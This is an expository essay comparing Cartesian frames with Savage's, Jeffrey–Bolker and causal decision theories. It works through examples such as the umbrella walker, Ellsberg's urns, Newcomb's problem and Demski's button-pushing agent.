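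An act can still have the same value in every state, as staying at home did for the walker. If a frame's worlds recorded the weather, the row for staying at home would contain two worlds, home in rain and home in sun. We could tell that they are equally good only from her preferences, which the frame leaves out.

### A world without the agent

C3 adds a column to C2 for a meteor that hits the earth before the walker is born. Whether she has an umbrella doesn't arise in that case, so every row has the same entry, m, in that column.

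| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | ur | us | m |
| **never take it** | nr | ns | m |
| **take it only in rain** | ur | ns | m |
| **take it only in sun** | nr | us | m |

Savage's theory has trouble with this column. He defined a consequence as something that may happen to the person, and nothing happens to someone who never exists. His full set of acts would also include one that leaves her dry and free even if she never exists. A Cartesian frame only needs a world in each cell, and m is a world.

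C3 can therefore represent what the walker can ensure, even though she cannot ensure that she exists. She cannot ensure that she has an umbrella, but she can ensure the proposition {ur, us, m}, which says that she has one if there is no meteor.

Strictly speaking, however, she controls nothing. Every row contains m, so every ensurable proposition must contain m and every preventable proposition must exclude it. Therefore none of the 32 propositions about the five worlds is both ensurable and preventable, as control requires. This result is severe, especially because a frame has no probabilities and so treats a one-in-a-billion meteor like ordinary rain. Garrabrant suggests counting what an agent can ensure or prevent as its outputs, instead of only what it can control. Another remedy is to assume that there is no meteor, after which she controls the same propositions as in C2.

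The meteor is also observable, although the walker does not exist in the world where it strikes. For any options a and b, the option "a if the meteor strikes, otherwise b" must match b in rain and sun, and must lead to m in the meteor column. Option b already does this, so she always has the required option. All eight propositions that can be built from rain, sun and meteor are observable in C3.

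Garrabrant explains that an agent in a frame can observe a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact. An agent whose choices make no difference meets this condition automatically. The extreme case is a bystander with one option, facing four columns that contain ur, nr, us and ns. The bystander can observe all sixteen propositions about those worlds and control none. In the dual frame, an agent chooses directly among the four worlds, so it can control the fourteen non-trivial propositions. It can observe only the two trivial ones, because it could falsify any other proposition it tried to condition on.

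This explains the result, though "observable" is a misleading word for it. We would not ordinarily say that the walker can see the meteor, or that a powerless bystander must be well informed. The definition requires only that the agent have every policy that depends on the fact, and she does here because each such policy has the same outcomes as an option she already has. If we add probabilities and utilities, the meteor also never changes which row is best, because its column contributes P(m) × u(m) to the expected utility of every row.

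## Where do the states come from if they are not fixed in advance?

The student deciding whether to study replaced the states "pass" and "fail" with "I would pass either way", "I would pass only if I studied" and "I would fail either way". Each new state assigns one result to studying and one to not studying, so it is a function from acts to outcomes. She left out a fourth function, in which she would pass only if she did not study.

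### States as functions from acts to outcomes

The same construction works for any list of acts and outcomes. In *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, Schipper (2016) calls the resulting set of functions the canonical state space. He traces it to Jeffrey by way of the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In his example, someone can own a firm or not, and ends up with $100 or nothing.

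| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **own** | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **don't own** | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

With n acts and k outcomes there are kⁿ states, because each act can lead to any of the k outcomes. Savage's theorem counts every function from these states to outcomes as an act, and requires a ranking of all k^(kⁿ) of them. Starting with two acts and two outcomes gives 4 states and 16 acts to rank, while starting with three of each gives 27 states and about 7.6 trillion acts.

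Most of the 16 acts contradict the descriptions of the states. The constant act that pays $100 would have to pay it in s₄, where neither of the original acts, owning the firm or not owning it, leads to $100. Schipper calls such acts incoherent. A coherent act gives, in each state, an outcome that one of the original acts would produce there. That leaves one possible outcome in s₁, two each in s₂ and s₃, and one in s₄, so only 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of the 16 acts are coherent. Neither constant act is among them. The mathematician Robert Aumann made a similar complaint in a 1971 letter to Savage, whose theory allows an act under which "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise".

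Adding the missing acts to the original list does not help. With 16 original acts there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states, and Savage's theorem then requires 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ acts. No table can contain both every possible row and every possible column, because the first would require more rows than columns and the second more columns than rows.

Each column e of a frame determines a function from acts to outcomes, which takes each option a to the world a · e. A frame can use any selection of such functions, and adding a column does not require adding rows. The student's frame has two rows whether it has two, three or four columns.

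If the entries are whole worlds, many functions from options to worlds make no sense as columns. The walker has two options and four worlds, so there are 16 functions. Only four of them put a world with an umbrella in the row "umbrella" and a world without one in the row "none". The umbrella matrix uses two of these four, "rain" and "sun". In one of the remaining two, it rains only if she takes the umbrella, and in the other, it rains only if she leaves it at home.

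### What depends on the list of states

Leaving out a column can make someone appear to violate Savage's postulates. Schipper shows this with Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, in which an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets A and B, and then between C and D. Schipper added the "brown" column.

| | red | green | blue | brown |
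|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| **B** | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **C** | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| **D** | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer A to B and D to C, because the chances of winning with A and D are known. If the three official colours are the only states, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. A and B both pay nothing on blue, and changing that payment to $100 turns A into C and B into D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

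Suppose the person does not quite trust the experimenter and acts as if the urn held 30 balls of each official colour and one brown ball. The expected payments are then about $34 for A, $33 for B, $66 for C and $67 for D, so she maximises expected utility by choosing A over B and D over C. People's choices alone do not rule out this explanation, although few who choose this way are likely to be thinking of brown balls.

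An observer who wants to be safe might therefore include every column, but the agent will never find out which one was actual. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) discusses another of Ellsberg's examples, with two urns. One holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other 100 balls in an unknown mixture. A person picks an urn and bets on the colour of a ball drawn from it. If a state specifies which colour each urn would yield, there are four states and 16 functions from states to winning or losing, but only four bets are on offer. Since she draws from one urn, she never learns what the other would have yielded. An entrepreneur who starts a business in one industry likewise never learns how she would have done in another.

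Gilboa and colleagues conclude that Savage's postulates are more compelling when the states come with the problem than when a theorist constructs them. If someone prefers the urn with known contents, we can convince her that she violates the sure-thing principle only by asking her about the event "black from the known urn and red from the other, or the reverse", which she cannot observe. This is a good objection to requiring preferences over all 16 functions, but a weaker one against a frame that merely includes the four columns, because a frame doesn't require anyone to rank acts that are not among its rows.

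One could instead keep only the coherent acts. In Schipper's example, all four of them pay $100 in s₁ and nothing in s₄, so no choice among them can reveal how likely the person thinks those two states are. If she maximises expected utility, this doesn't matter. But Schipper shows that it can matter to a cautious agent who considers several probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected value. Take these two acts:

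| | first state | second state | third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 132 | 0 | −36 |
| **b** | 36 | 60 | −36 |

Suppose the agent considers the distributions (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The lowest expected value is 24 for a and 20 for b, so she chooses a. If we delete the third state and keep the relative probabilities of the other two, the lowest values are 44 for a and 48 for b, so she chooses b. Whether we can delete a column with the same entry in every row without changing the choice therefore depends on the decision rule.

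*States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing states with "contingencies". These need not resolve all uncertainty, but an observer could in principle find out an agent's preferences over functions from contingencies to outcomes. In simple enough problems, contingencies and states are the same.

Another approach starts without any states. An agent ranks short programs written in her own language, such as "if it will rain, take the umbrella, else leave it". If her ranking satisfies suitable axioms, a theorem like Savage's guarantees that there are sets of states and outcomes for which the programs can be interpreted as functions from states to outcomes. The states are then part of an explanation of her preferences, and she need not have thought of them herself. A different extension of Savage's theorem covers an agent whose states and outcomes change as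 she becomes aware of new possibilities. Both approaches derive from preferences something that the author of a frame has to specify directly.

### Dependency hypotheses

Philosophers reached the same functions through causal decision theory. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) hold that someone weighing a major decision should ask what each act would lead to. They call an answer such as "if I took the umbrella, I would stay dry" a counterfactual. David Lewis used the term "dependency hypothesis" for a full account of how outcomes depend causally on the agent's choice. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that, in the simplest case, a dependency hypothesis is a conjunction of counterfactuals, one for each act. For example, "I would pass only if I studied" combines "if I studied, I would pass" with "if I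 did not study, I would fail".

Lewis's rule is to choose the act A that maximises

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K),

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, and V is the value of the act together with the hypothesis. The probability of K is the same whichever act we are evaluating, as in Savage's formula.

This simple version assumes that each act would have a definite outcome. Gallow tests this assumption with a bet that costs $100 and pays back $1 if a coin lands heads, so whoever takes it loses $99 or $100. But perhaps there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then neither "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" nor "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" is true in any world. Both have probability zero, so a formula that multiplies these probabilities by the losses gives the bet a value of zero and wrongly implies that taking it is permissible. Lewis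 avoided this by letting a dependency hypothesis specify the objective chances that each act would produce.

A frame makes the simple assumption, since each cell contains exactly one world. The definition of a frame allows two ways to represent the bet. We could use the columns "the coin would land heads" and "the coin would land tails", but that assumes there is a fact about how the coin would land, which is in doubt. Or we could use less detailed worlds, so that the entry for taking the bet is just "holds a ticket with an even chance of paying $1".

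Skyrms did not want to rely on unexplained counterfactuals, and described the hypotheses as specifying the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence when she decides. Gallow proves that this difference does not affect expected utility under certain conditions, including that one set of hypotheses is a more detailed version of the other and that the hypotheses in both sets determine the chances once the act is given. It is harder to say which facts are outside the agent's influence.

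### Newcomb's problem in three frames

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. His predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

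The four worlds differ in how many boxes she takes and whether the opaque box is full (F) or empty (E). World 1F is worth $1,000,000, 1E nothing, 2F $1,001,000 and 2E $1,000. We can arrange these worlds in at least three frames.

| | contents frame: full | contents frame: empty | accuracy frame: right | accuracy frame: wrong | perfect-predictor frame: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **take one** | 1F | 1E | 1F | 1E | 1F |
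| **take both** | 2F | 2E | 2E | 2F | 2E |

Garrabrant and colleagues use the contents frame when they introduce decision matrices. The accuracy frame has the same rows, but its two columns are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The perfect-predictor frame keeps only the "right" column.

"The opaque box is full" is the proposition {1F, 2F}. In the contents frame, each row contains one world where the box is full and one where it is empty, so the player can neither ensure nor prevent the proposition. The same holds in the accuracy frame. In the perfect-predictor frame, taking one box ensures that the opaque box is full and taking both prevents it, so the proposition is controllable. Raising the predictor's accuracy from 99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent would not give the player control, because the "wrong" column would remain.

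The frames also differ in what she could gain from more information. If she could see into the opaque box, the contents frame would gain the rows "take one if full, otherwise both" and "take both if full, otherwise one". She would then control whether the prediction was right, much as the walker with a forecast controls whether she has an umbrella exactly when it rains. If she could observe whether the prediction was right, the accuracy frame would gain the row "take one if right, otherwise both". This policy leads to 1F or 2F, so it ensures that the opaque box is full, and the opposite policy ensures that it is empty. But it is hard to imagine her having either policy, since whether the prediction is right depends partly on what she then chooses.

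Suppose that the player values only money, and each dollar equally. If q is her probability that the opaque box is full, and it is the same whichever act we evaluate, then in the contents frame

EU(take one) = 1,000,000q

EU(take both) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is. In the accuracy frame, with a probability of 0.99 that the prediction is right,

EU(take one) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

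EU(take both) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Taking one box remains better as long as the probability of a correct prediction is above 0.5005. With a perfect predictor she needs no probabilities, because she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

The columns of the contents frame and the accuracy frame are independent of the player's act in different senses. Her choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so "full" and "empty" are causally independent of it. They are not probabilistically independent of it, since the box is full with probability 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both. In the accuracy frame, "right" has probability 0.99 given either act, so it is probabilistically independent of her choice, but it still depends causally on what she does. If the box is already full, for example, taking one box makes the prediction right and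 taking both makes it wrong. Causal decision theorists therefore reject the accuracy frame's columns as states. Evidential decision theorists can use either frame, as long as they let the column probabilities in the contents frame vary with the row.

All three frames keep combinatorial independence. If a perfect predictor made 1E and 2F impossible, the contents frame would have two cells that describe no possible world. The perfect-predictor frame has no such cells because its single column contains neither 1E nor 2F. A single column also works for two identical copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The column is "my copy does what I do", and its entries are the world where both confess and the world where both stay silent.

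So whoever builds a frame can choose its columns freely, as long as every option is compatible with every column. The definition doesn't determine which of the three frames describes the player's situation. Someone has to decide first whether the predictor's past act or the accuracy of his prediction belongs to the environment, a question causal and evidential decision theorists were already arguing about.

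### All four columns at once

We could try to avoid the choice by using every function that assigns a 1-world to taking one box and a 2-world to taking both.

| | full either way | empty either way | full only if she takes one | full only if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **take one** | 1F | 1E | 1F | 1E |
| **take both** | 2F | 2E | 2E | 2F |

The contents frame consists of the columns "full either way" and "empty either way", and the accuracy frame of the other two. Let the probabilities of the four columns be x, y, r and w, from left to right. Then

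EU(take one) = 1,000,000(x + r)

EU(take both) = 1,000,000(x + w) + 1,000

Taking one box is better exactly when r − w is greater than 0.001, where r is the probability the player gives to the box being full only if she takes one box, and w is the probability she gives to it being full only if she takes both.

A causal decision theorist reads the column headings as claims about what her choice would bring about. Since the choice cannot change the contents, r and w are both zero, and she should take both boxes. An evidential decision theorist wants the matrix to reproduce the conditional probabilities, so that the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 in the first row and 0.01 in the second:

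x + r = 0.99

x + w = 0.01

As the four probabilities add up to 1, it follows that y = x, r = 0.99 − x and w = 0.01 − x. Any x from 0 to 0.01 will do. Three of the possibilities are:

| full either way | empty either way | full only if she takes one | full only if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |

All of them give expected utilities of 990,000 and 11,000, so the player's choice between her two acts cannot distinguish them. Experience cannot distinguish them either. If she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, she learns that the column was either "empty either way" or "full only if she takes one", but neither she nor anyone else can find out which.

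The middle set of probabilities comes from multiplying, for each column, the conditional probabilities of the outcomes it assigns to the acts. For "full only if she takes one", this gives 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The method works for any finite number of acts and outcomes, so a matrix with enough columns can always reproduce an evidential decision theorist's probabilities while giving each column the same probability in every row. As the matrix grows, the conditional probabilities leave the column probabilities less determinate. With three acts and three outcomes, the probabilities of the 27 columns involve 26 free numbers, and the conditional probabilities place only six constraints on them.

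Evidential decision theorists treat these column probabilities as only bookkeeping, whereas causal decision theorists take them to measure the player's confidence in counterfactuals. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco argues that the two are hard to keep apart, because once an agent updates on having performed an act, her confidence in counterfactuals about that act becomes equal to the conditional probabilities.

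Suppose the player accepts r = w = 0, gives "full either way" probability 0.5, and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Before choosing, she gives "if I took one box, it would be full" probability 0.5. When she learns that she has taken one, the predictor's reliability raises her probability for "full either way" to 0.495/0.5 = 0.99, so the counterfactual now has probability 0.99 too. A causal decision theorist can reply that she should be guided by the probabilities she has while deciding, but that reply relies on a view about when an agent should consult her beliefs, and the matrix does not contain one.

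### Theories that let acts affect states

In a passage that Spohn quotes, Savage questions whether it is good, or even possible, to insist that "acts are without influence on events and events without influence on well-being". Several theorists tried to do without this restriction long before Cartesian frames were introduced.

The simplest method, which Fishburn proposed, is to give each act its own probability distribution over consequences. For the student, passing and failing would have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 if she studies, and 0.2 and 0.8 if she does not. She no longer needs states that specify what would happen under each act. Fishburn also showed how to convert such a model back into one of Savage's kind by taking the functions from acts to consequences as states. Spohn thinks this is unnatural because it reintroduces counterfactuals, and he prefers the model with one distribution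 for each act. The weakness of that model in 1977 was that nobody could derive all its distributions from preferences alone. Balch and Fishburn had derived them only by adding gambles with probabilities given in advance.

The measurement theorists Duncan Luce and David Krantz let an act assign consequences in only some states. Someone who decides to fly cannot have a car crash on the way, so the act of flying has no consequence in the state "car crash". Their approach allows empty cells in the decision matrix, so it lacks the combinatorial independence that Cartesian frames keep.

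To see how this works in Newcomb's problem, take the four worlds as states, with probabilities of 0.495 for 1F, 0.005 for 1E, 0.005 for 2F and 0.495 for 2E. Taking one box has consequences only in 1F and 1E, so its expected utility is an average over those two:

EU(take one) = (0.495 × 1,000,000 + 0.005 × 0)/0.5 = 990,000

The 0.5 is the probability that the player takes one box. An act has consequences in exactly the states where the agent performs it, so a theory that assigns those states a probability also assigns one to the act. Spohn objects that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for the acts it is choosing between.

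He therefore suggests reading an act limited to certain states as an ordinary Savage act, considered on the supposition that the agent has learned that one of those states obtains. The value of "take the umbrella", limited to rain, is then how much the walker would like taking it if she had learned that it was raining. On this reading, Luce and Krantz make no progress on acts that influence states, because a follower of Savage would calculate the same value.

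Luce and Krantz do generalise Savage in their treatment of utility, which is what Spohn's title refers to. Savage assigns utilities to consequences alone, while Luce and Krantz can assign them to combinations of a state and a consequence. If the walker likes having an umbrella more in rain than in sun, they can give it a utility of 6 in rain and 4 in sun, without splitting "has an umbrella" into two consequences. Spohn's verdict on the probabilities is less secure than the one on utilities, because it depends on his ban on probabilities for acts. Someone who agrees with Joyce or Rabinowicz that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to acts may take Luce and Krantz's theory at face value, in which case the theory does allow acts to influence states.

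Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, credits the economist Jacques Drèze with the pioneering attempt to allow for influence over the state within a theory based on choices. Drèze started in 1961 from a theory that combines states with lotteries. Under one of its axioms, people do not care whether they learn the result of a lottery before or after the state becomes known. Drèze dropped this axiom because someone who can influence the state may want to know the result first.

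Suppose a coin toss decides whether the student will win a prize for passing the exam or for failing it, and she cares only about the prize. If she sees the coin before deciding whether to study, she can study when passing wins, which gives her a 0.9 chance of the prize, and not study when failing wins, which gives her a 0.8 chance. Her chance before the toss is therefore 0.85. If the toss comes after the exam, her chance is one half whatever she does. Her willingness to pay for the earlier toss is evidence that she thinks she can affect her exam result.

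In Drèze's theory, the agent acts as if she could pick the most favourable probability distribution from a set, but the theory leaves implicit what she does to bring it about. Karni includes these actions in the model. He replaces states with "effects", whose probabilities can depend on the agent's actions, and lets her bet money on the effects. She may receive information before choosing, so she ranks strategies, each of which specifies an action and a bet for every observation she might make. For example, a patient might learn his cholesterol level from a blood test, and then choose a diet (the action) and an insurance policy (the bet). The effect is his state of health.

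Karni's axioms yield a unique probability for each combination of effect and observation, given each action, without Savage's assumption that a consequence is equally valuable in every state. Instead, Karni uses preferences to identify bets whose payments exactly offset the good or harm the effects do. This requires other assumptions. For example, how strongly the patient prefers one sum of money to another, in a given state of health, must not depend on his diet or his blood test result. He must also rank every strategy, including many that no insurer would offer.

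Karni's theory can distinguish the student's case from the walker's, but the two can look the same as frames. The student's columns can be "pass" and "fail", just as the walker's are "rain" and "sun", and both frames have two rows and four different worlds. Karni would make the probability of passing depend on whether the student studies, but a frame has no probabilities. If we add a single probability distribution over its columns, the student again needs columns such as "I would pass only if I studied". If we add a separate distribution for each row, she can keep "pass" and "fail", but each probability is then assigned to a combination of an act and a column, as in Fishburn's model and Karni's.

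## How do Cartesian frames differ from Jeffrey–Bolker theory?

Jeffrey–Bolker theory and Cartesian frames both treat "she takes the umbrella" as a proposition like any other, whereas Savage's events do not include it. Jeffrey wrote that "the human agent is taken to be part of nature" (quoted in Wolfgang Schwarz's *Objects of Choice*, 2020). His chapter *Decision* therefore uses a single space in which each point represents both a choice by the agent and a state of the rest of nature. The set W can play the same role in a frame.

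Jeffrey–Bolker theory adds probabilities and desirabilities to these propositions, while a Cartesian frame adds rows and columns, which determine what the agent can bring about.

### Acts and ensurable propositions

Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true, and Garrabrant and colleagues think this definition fits frames well. The closest equivalent in a frame is an ensurable proposition, which contains every world in some row. C1, the umbrella matrix, has seven ensurable propositions: {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, the four propositions that contain three worlds each, and W itself.

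The walker and the being who controls the weather are indistinguishable in Jeffrey's theory but have different frames. The being's frame is the dual of C1, in which {ur, nr} and {us, ns} are ensurable and {ur, us} is not. A frame therefore contains the causal judgement that Jeffrey's theory lacks, but only because someone made that judgement when choosing the rows and columns.

Being able to ensure a proposition takes more than being able to make it true. Schwarz describes someone who finds a blueberry shrub but suspects it may be a poisonous tutsan. If she ate a berry, she would make it true that she eats a blueberry. But eating a blueberry cannot be the option she evaluates, because the calculation would then ignore the risk of poisoning. Schwarz considers excluding such propositions by requiring that she could become certain of an option just by deciding on it. A frame excludes them if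 it has a column for each kind of shrub. The row for eating then contains one world with a blueberry and one with a poisonous berry, so she can ensure that she eats a berry from this shrub, but not that she eats a blueberry.

If an agent can ensure a proposition, she can also ensure anything that follows from it. The walker can ensure that she has an umbrella, so she can also ensure that she has an umbrella or it rains. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) accepts this consequence because doing so avoids separating an agent's immediate outputs from everything else the agent controls. But "she has an umbrella or it rains" is hardly a third option besides taking or leaving the umbrella.

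To avoid this kind of redundancy, Schwarz suggests that a proposition should count as an option only if no other option entails it. Among the ensurable propositions of C1, only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} meet this condition. These are the walker's two rows, and they partition W, as David Lewis thought an agent's options should.

The same rule fails for the driver, whose worlds are only numbers. The highway ensures {5} and the seaside road ensures {1, 5, 7}. Since {5} entails {1, 5, 7}, the seaside road would not count as an option, even though it is the best road when sun is likely enough. A row contains more information than the set of worlds in it, because it also shows which world goes with which column.

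### Options that overlap

When the walker has a forecast, her options overlap. In C2, "always take it" is {ur, us} and "take it only in rain" is {ur, ns}, so both contain ur. Every world in C2 belongs to two of the four rows, so the rows do not partition W.

This affects how much the options appear to be worth, as an example constructed for this comparison shows. Suppose the walker follows "take it only in rain" with probability 0.7 and each of the other three policies with probability 0.1. Rain has probability 0.5 whichever policy she follows. She has an umbrella in the rain if her policy is "always" or "only in rain", so ur has probability 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.4. Similarly, us and nr each have probability 0.1, and ns has probability 0.4.

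These are the probabilities from the earlier example of Jeffrey's theory. If we also keep its utilities of 6 for ur, 4 for us, 0 for nr and 10 for ns, the four policies have the following values.

| | worlds in the row | expected utility over columns | desirability of the proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | ur, us | 5 | 5.6 |
| **never take it** | nr, ns | 5 | 8 |
| **take it only in rain** | ur, ns | 8 | 8 |
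| **take it only in sun** | nr, us | 2 | 2 |

For "never", the two calculations are

expected utility = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

desirability = (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 8

The proposition {nr, ns} is true whenever she has no umbrella, whatever her policy. Only a fifth of its probability comes from the policy of never taking one, while seven tenths comes from sunny days when she follows the forecast. Learning that she has no umbrella is therefore good evidence of sun, even though learning that her policy is never to take one gives no evidence about the weather.

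If the walker chose among these four propositions by their desirability, she would be indifferent between never taking an umbrella and taking one only in rain. But she should prefer the second policy, because the two lead to the same world when it is sunny and "never" leads to a worse one when it rains. Jeffrey's formula correctly assigns 8 to the news that she has no umbrella. The mistake is to use that proposition to represent the policy of never taking one.

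The two values for "only in rain" are the same only because "always" and "never" are equally probable. If their probabilities were 0.2 and 0, the expected utility of "only in rain" would still be 8, but the desirability of {ur, ns} would fall to 7.75.

### Acts as conjunctions of conditionals

The same problem arises when philosophers try to express Savage's acts as propositions. Jeffrey once suggested treating an act as a conjunction of material conditionals, one for each state. A material conditional "if S, then O" is true whenever S is false or O is true. The act "Take it only in rain" becomes "if it rains, she has an umbrella, and if it is sunny, she has none", which is true in exactly ur and ns.

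Joyce argued that this account of acts "cannot be correct", an objection Schwarz discusses in *Overlapping acts*. Suppose it is raining, so any material conditional that starts "if it is sunny" is true. By taking her umbrella, the walker would make it true that if it rains she has an umbrella, and that if it is sunny she finds a fortune in the street. She couldn't bring about the fortune on a sunny day, but if this conjunction counted as one of her acts, it could easily have the highest expected utility.

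Schwarz replies that this shows only that some propositions an agent can make true are not available acts, and that the available acts could still be conjunctions of conditionals. Joyce also claimed that, if it is raining, there is no distinction between two such conjunctions that differ only about what happens if it is sunny, but Schwarz answers that they are still different propositions. A frame gives some support to Schwarz's first reply, because it shows which conjunctions to leave out. The walker cannot ensure the conjunction about the fortune, since no row has a fortune in its sunny column.

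Schwarz nevertheless doubts Jeffrey's suggestion for other reasons. If the walker takes her umbrella on a rainy day, she makes the propositions for both the "always" policy (expected utility 5) and the "only in rain" policy (expected utility 8) true, so she seems to have performed both the best act and a worse one. An observer also cannot tell from her choice which policy she prefers.

Schwarz considers a problem with conditional probabilities more serious and illustrates it with two acts. The entries show each outcome and its probability.

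| | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **A₁** | O₁ (0.1) | O₂ (0.4) |
| **A₂** | O₁ (0.4) | O₃ (0.1) |

The probability of O₂ given A₁ should be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But if A₁ is the proposition "if S₁, then O₁, and if S₂, then O₂", it is also true when the agent performs A₂ in S₁, which adds 0.4 to the denominator and changes the answer to 0.4/0.9 = 4/9. The walker's 8 for "never" comes from a similar error.

Another option is to keep the conjunctions but use a different kind of conditional. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2006) takes the probability of "Y if X" to be the probability of Y given X. The desirability of a conjunction with one conditional for each state is the average desirability of the state–consequence pairs, weighted by the probabilities of the states. On the walker's scale, "no umbrella if it rains, and no umbrella if it is sunny" is worth 5, and "she has no umbrella" is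 worth 8. Savage's formula and Jeffrey's are then both correct, but they apply to different kinds of prospect.

Lewis and others proved that conditionals cannot in general have these probabilities if they obey the usual laws of logic and probability. So Bradley keeps the probabilities and gives up the assumption that conditionals form a Boolean algebra.

### Worlds that record the policy

A simpler solution is to let each world record the walker's policy as well as the weather and whether she has an umbrella. There are then eight worlds, two for each policy, and the rows no longer overlap. "Her policy is never to take it" is true in two worlds, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so its desirability is

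(0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 10)/0.1 = 5.

This equals the policy's expected utility over the columns, and the same holds for the other three policies. "She has no umbrella" is now a separate proposition, true in four of the eight worlds, and its desirability is still 8.

The general reason follows from an identity that Skyrms noted. When the acts form one partition and the states another, the desirability of an act is its expected utility, calculated using the probability of each state given that act. If the act is not evidence about the states, these probabilities equal the unconditional probabilities of the states.

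Even with detailed worlds, expected utility and desirability can differ if the act is evidence about the states. In Newcomb's problem, the rows of the contents frame, {1F, 1E} and {2F, 2E}, do not overlap. But if the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, taking one box has an expected utility of 500,000 over the columns and a desirability of 990,000. Adding more detail to the worlds would not remove this difference, which is what causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about.

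Recording the policy also limits what the walker can observe. Rain is observable in C2 because she has policies like "only in rain", which matches "always" in rain and "never" in sun. If the worlds record the policy, two different policies never lead to the same world, so no policy can match "always" in rain and "never" in sun, as the definition requires. She can then observe only propositions that are true in every cell or in none.

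She can still look out of the window, and coarsening the eight worlds back to four makes rain observable again. But no single level of detail suits both purposes here, because the desirability of each policy matches its expected utility only if the worlds record the policy, and if they do, her forecast doesn't meet the definition of observation.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz proposes something similar to recording the policy. People can never be entirely certain that their arms will move, or even of what they have decided, so any ordinary description of an act might be false. Such descriptions are also too crude for someone like an expert marksman, who can hold a rifle in thousands of slightly different ways and has no words for most of them.

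Schwarz therefore adds a new element to the agent's probability space for each internal state that can start an action. These elements do not describe anything, and the agent learns from experience what tends to follow them. A robot might learn that after choosing one of them it moves left with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. The members of A in a frame can also be labels that describe nothing, but they lie outside W, so they are not propositions unless the worlds record them.

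### Can there be a smallest proposition?

A frame needs a set of worlds because each cell of its matrix contains one. Bolker's theorem, by contrast, requires an atomless algebra of propositions, so no proposition in it describes a world completely.

This difference matters if we try to use both at once. Suppose the worlds of a frame with finitely many columns are the points on the line segment from the example of Bolker's algebra. Each row contains only finitely many points, so it has length zero and counts as impossible in Bolker's algebra. The agent's options would then have no place in her preference ranking.

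We can avoid this by cutting the segment into four pieces and treating them as the frame's worlds, ur, us, nr and ns, although the algebra can divide each piece further. Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to add such detail to a frame. Each coarse world corresponds to many detailed ones, so they use a second frame in which the agent chooses the coarse world and the environment fills in the detail. For example, if the coarse worlds are "umbrella" and "none", the environment might determine whether the umbrella by the door is red or blue.

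We could repeat this without end, say by recording one more coin toss each time. The propositions that can be expressed at some stage would form an atomless algebra, since another toss can always divide them. But Bolker's theorem also requires the algebra to be complete, and this one would not be. It would contain "the first head comes on toss 2", "the first head comes on toss 4" and so on, but not "the first head comes on an even-numbered toss", which could not be expressed at any stage. Each frame in the sequence would still have a definite set of worlds.

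### Preferences without worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that a rational agent does not need worlds. Demski opposes the view that an agent's preferences come from a computable utility function on complete physical descriptions of the universe. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a world would be an event that describes everything, and no such event need exist. The agent can assign values directly to whatever it can think about, including tables and chairs, as long as these values are consistent with Jeffrey's formula.

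One of Demski's examples is an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. A program that calculated this utility from a complete history of the world would search for a day on which the agent pushed the button, and would run forever if there were none. The utility function is therefore not computable.

The agent can still calculate how well it expects to do. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to pushing it on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0 at first. If it has not pushed the button after one day, the probability that it ever will falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. If it still has not pushed the button after three days, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility is about −7.8. Pushing the button would bring its utility to 10, so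 the agent should push it at once.

In a review of the essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that an agent should not have to define its preferences in terms of fundamental physics, but thinks Jeffrey–Bolker theory is at best part of a solution. In her view, a full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and explain how observations change the desirability of those propositions. Kosoy adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the problem while keeping a utility function, though it has its own drawbacks.

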